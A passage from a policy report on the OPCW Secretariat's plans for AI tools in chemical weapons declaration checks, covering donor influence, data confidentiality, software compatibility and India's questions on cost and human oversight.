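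Donors and hosts already seem to influence which AI work goes ahead. China hosted the training in Shanghai and Hangzhou, Morocco co-hosted the Rabat conference and Britain supported the Research Challenge. Workshops and research projects suit this kind of support because they have a clear end and need little confidential data. A declarations system, by contrast, needs years of maintenance and access to every state's submissions. Member states may reasonably object if one government pays for software used to check every state's declarations.

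### Confidential data, old systems and wary states

Even if the Secretariat had enough money, its Verification Division, information technology branch, confidentiality office and strategy office would have to coordinate the declarations system. The AI group also wants assessments of the effects on human rights and data protection. These checks will slow the work, but they should catch problems that would be harder to fix once staff depend on the system.

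The new tools would also have to work with software that is changing. The Executive Council's October 2025 agenda (OPCW, 2025) included progress on the Verification Information System, which handles declaration data, and on a new system for managing the organisation's resources. The AI group advised the Secretariat to consider compatibility with AI whenever it buys software. Following that advice now takes little effort. If the Secretariat ignores it, staff could have an AI tool that reads a declaration correctly but cannot pass the figures to the database they use.

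Member states have found it easier to support training than to agree on AI in verification. India's request for consultations on cost, staffing and human oversight is the most direct challenge to the AI group's plan, and no public reply is known. India did not reject the technology, but its questions need answers before the Secretariat can expect broad support. A pilot limited to states that volunteer their own declarations might answer some of them. Each state could check the software's record against the declaration it had submitted, and the Secretariat could report the errors, staff time and cost to the other member states.
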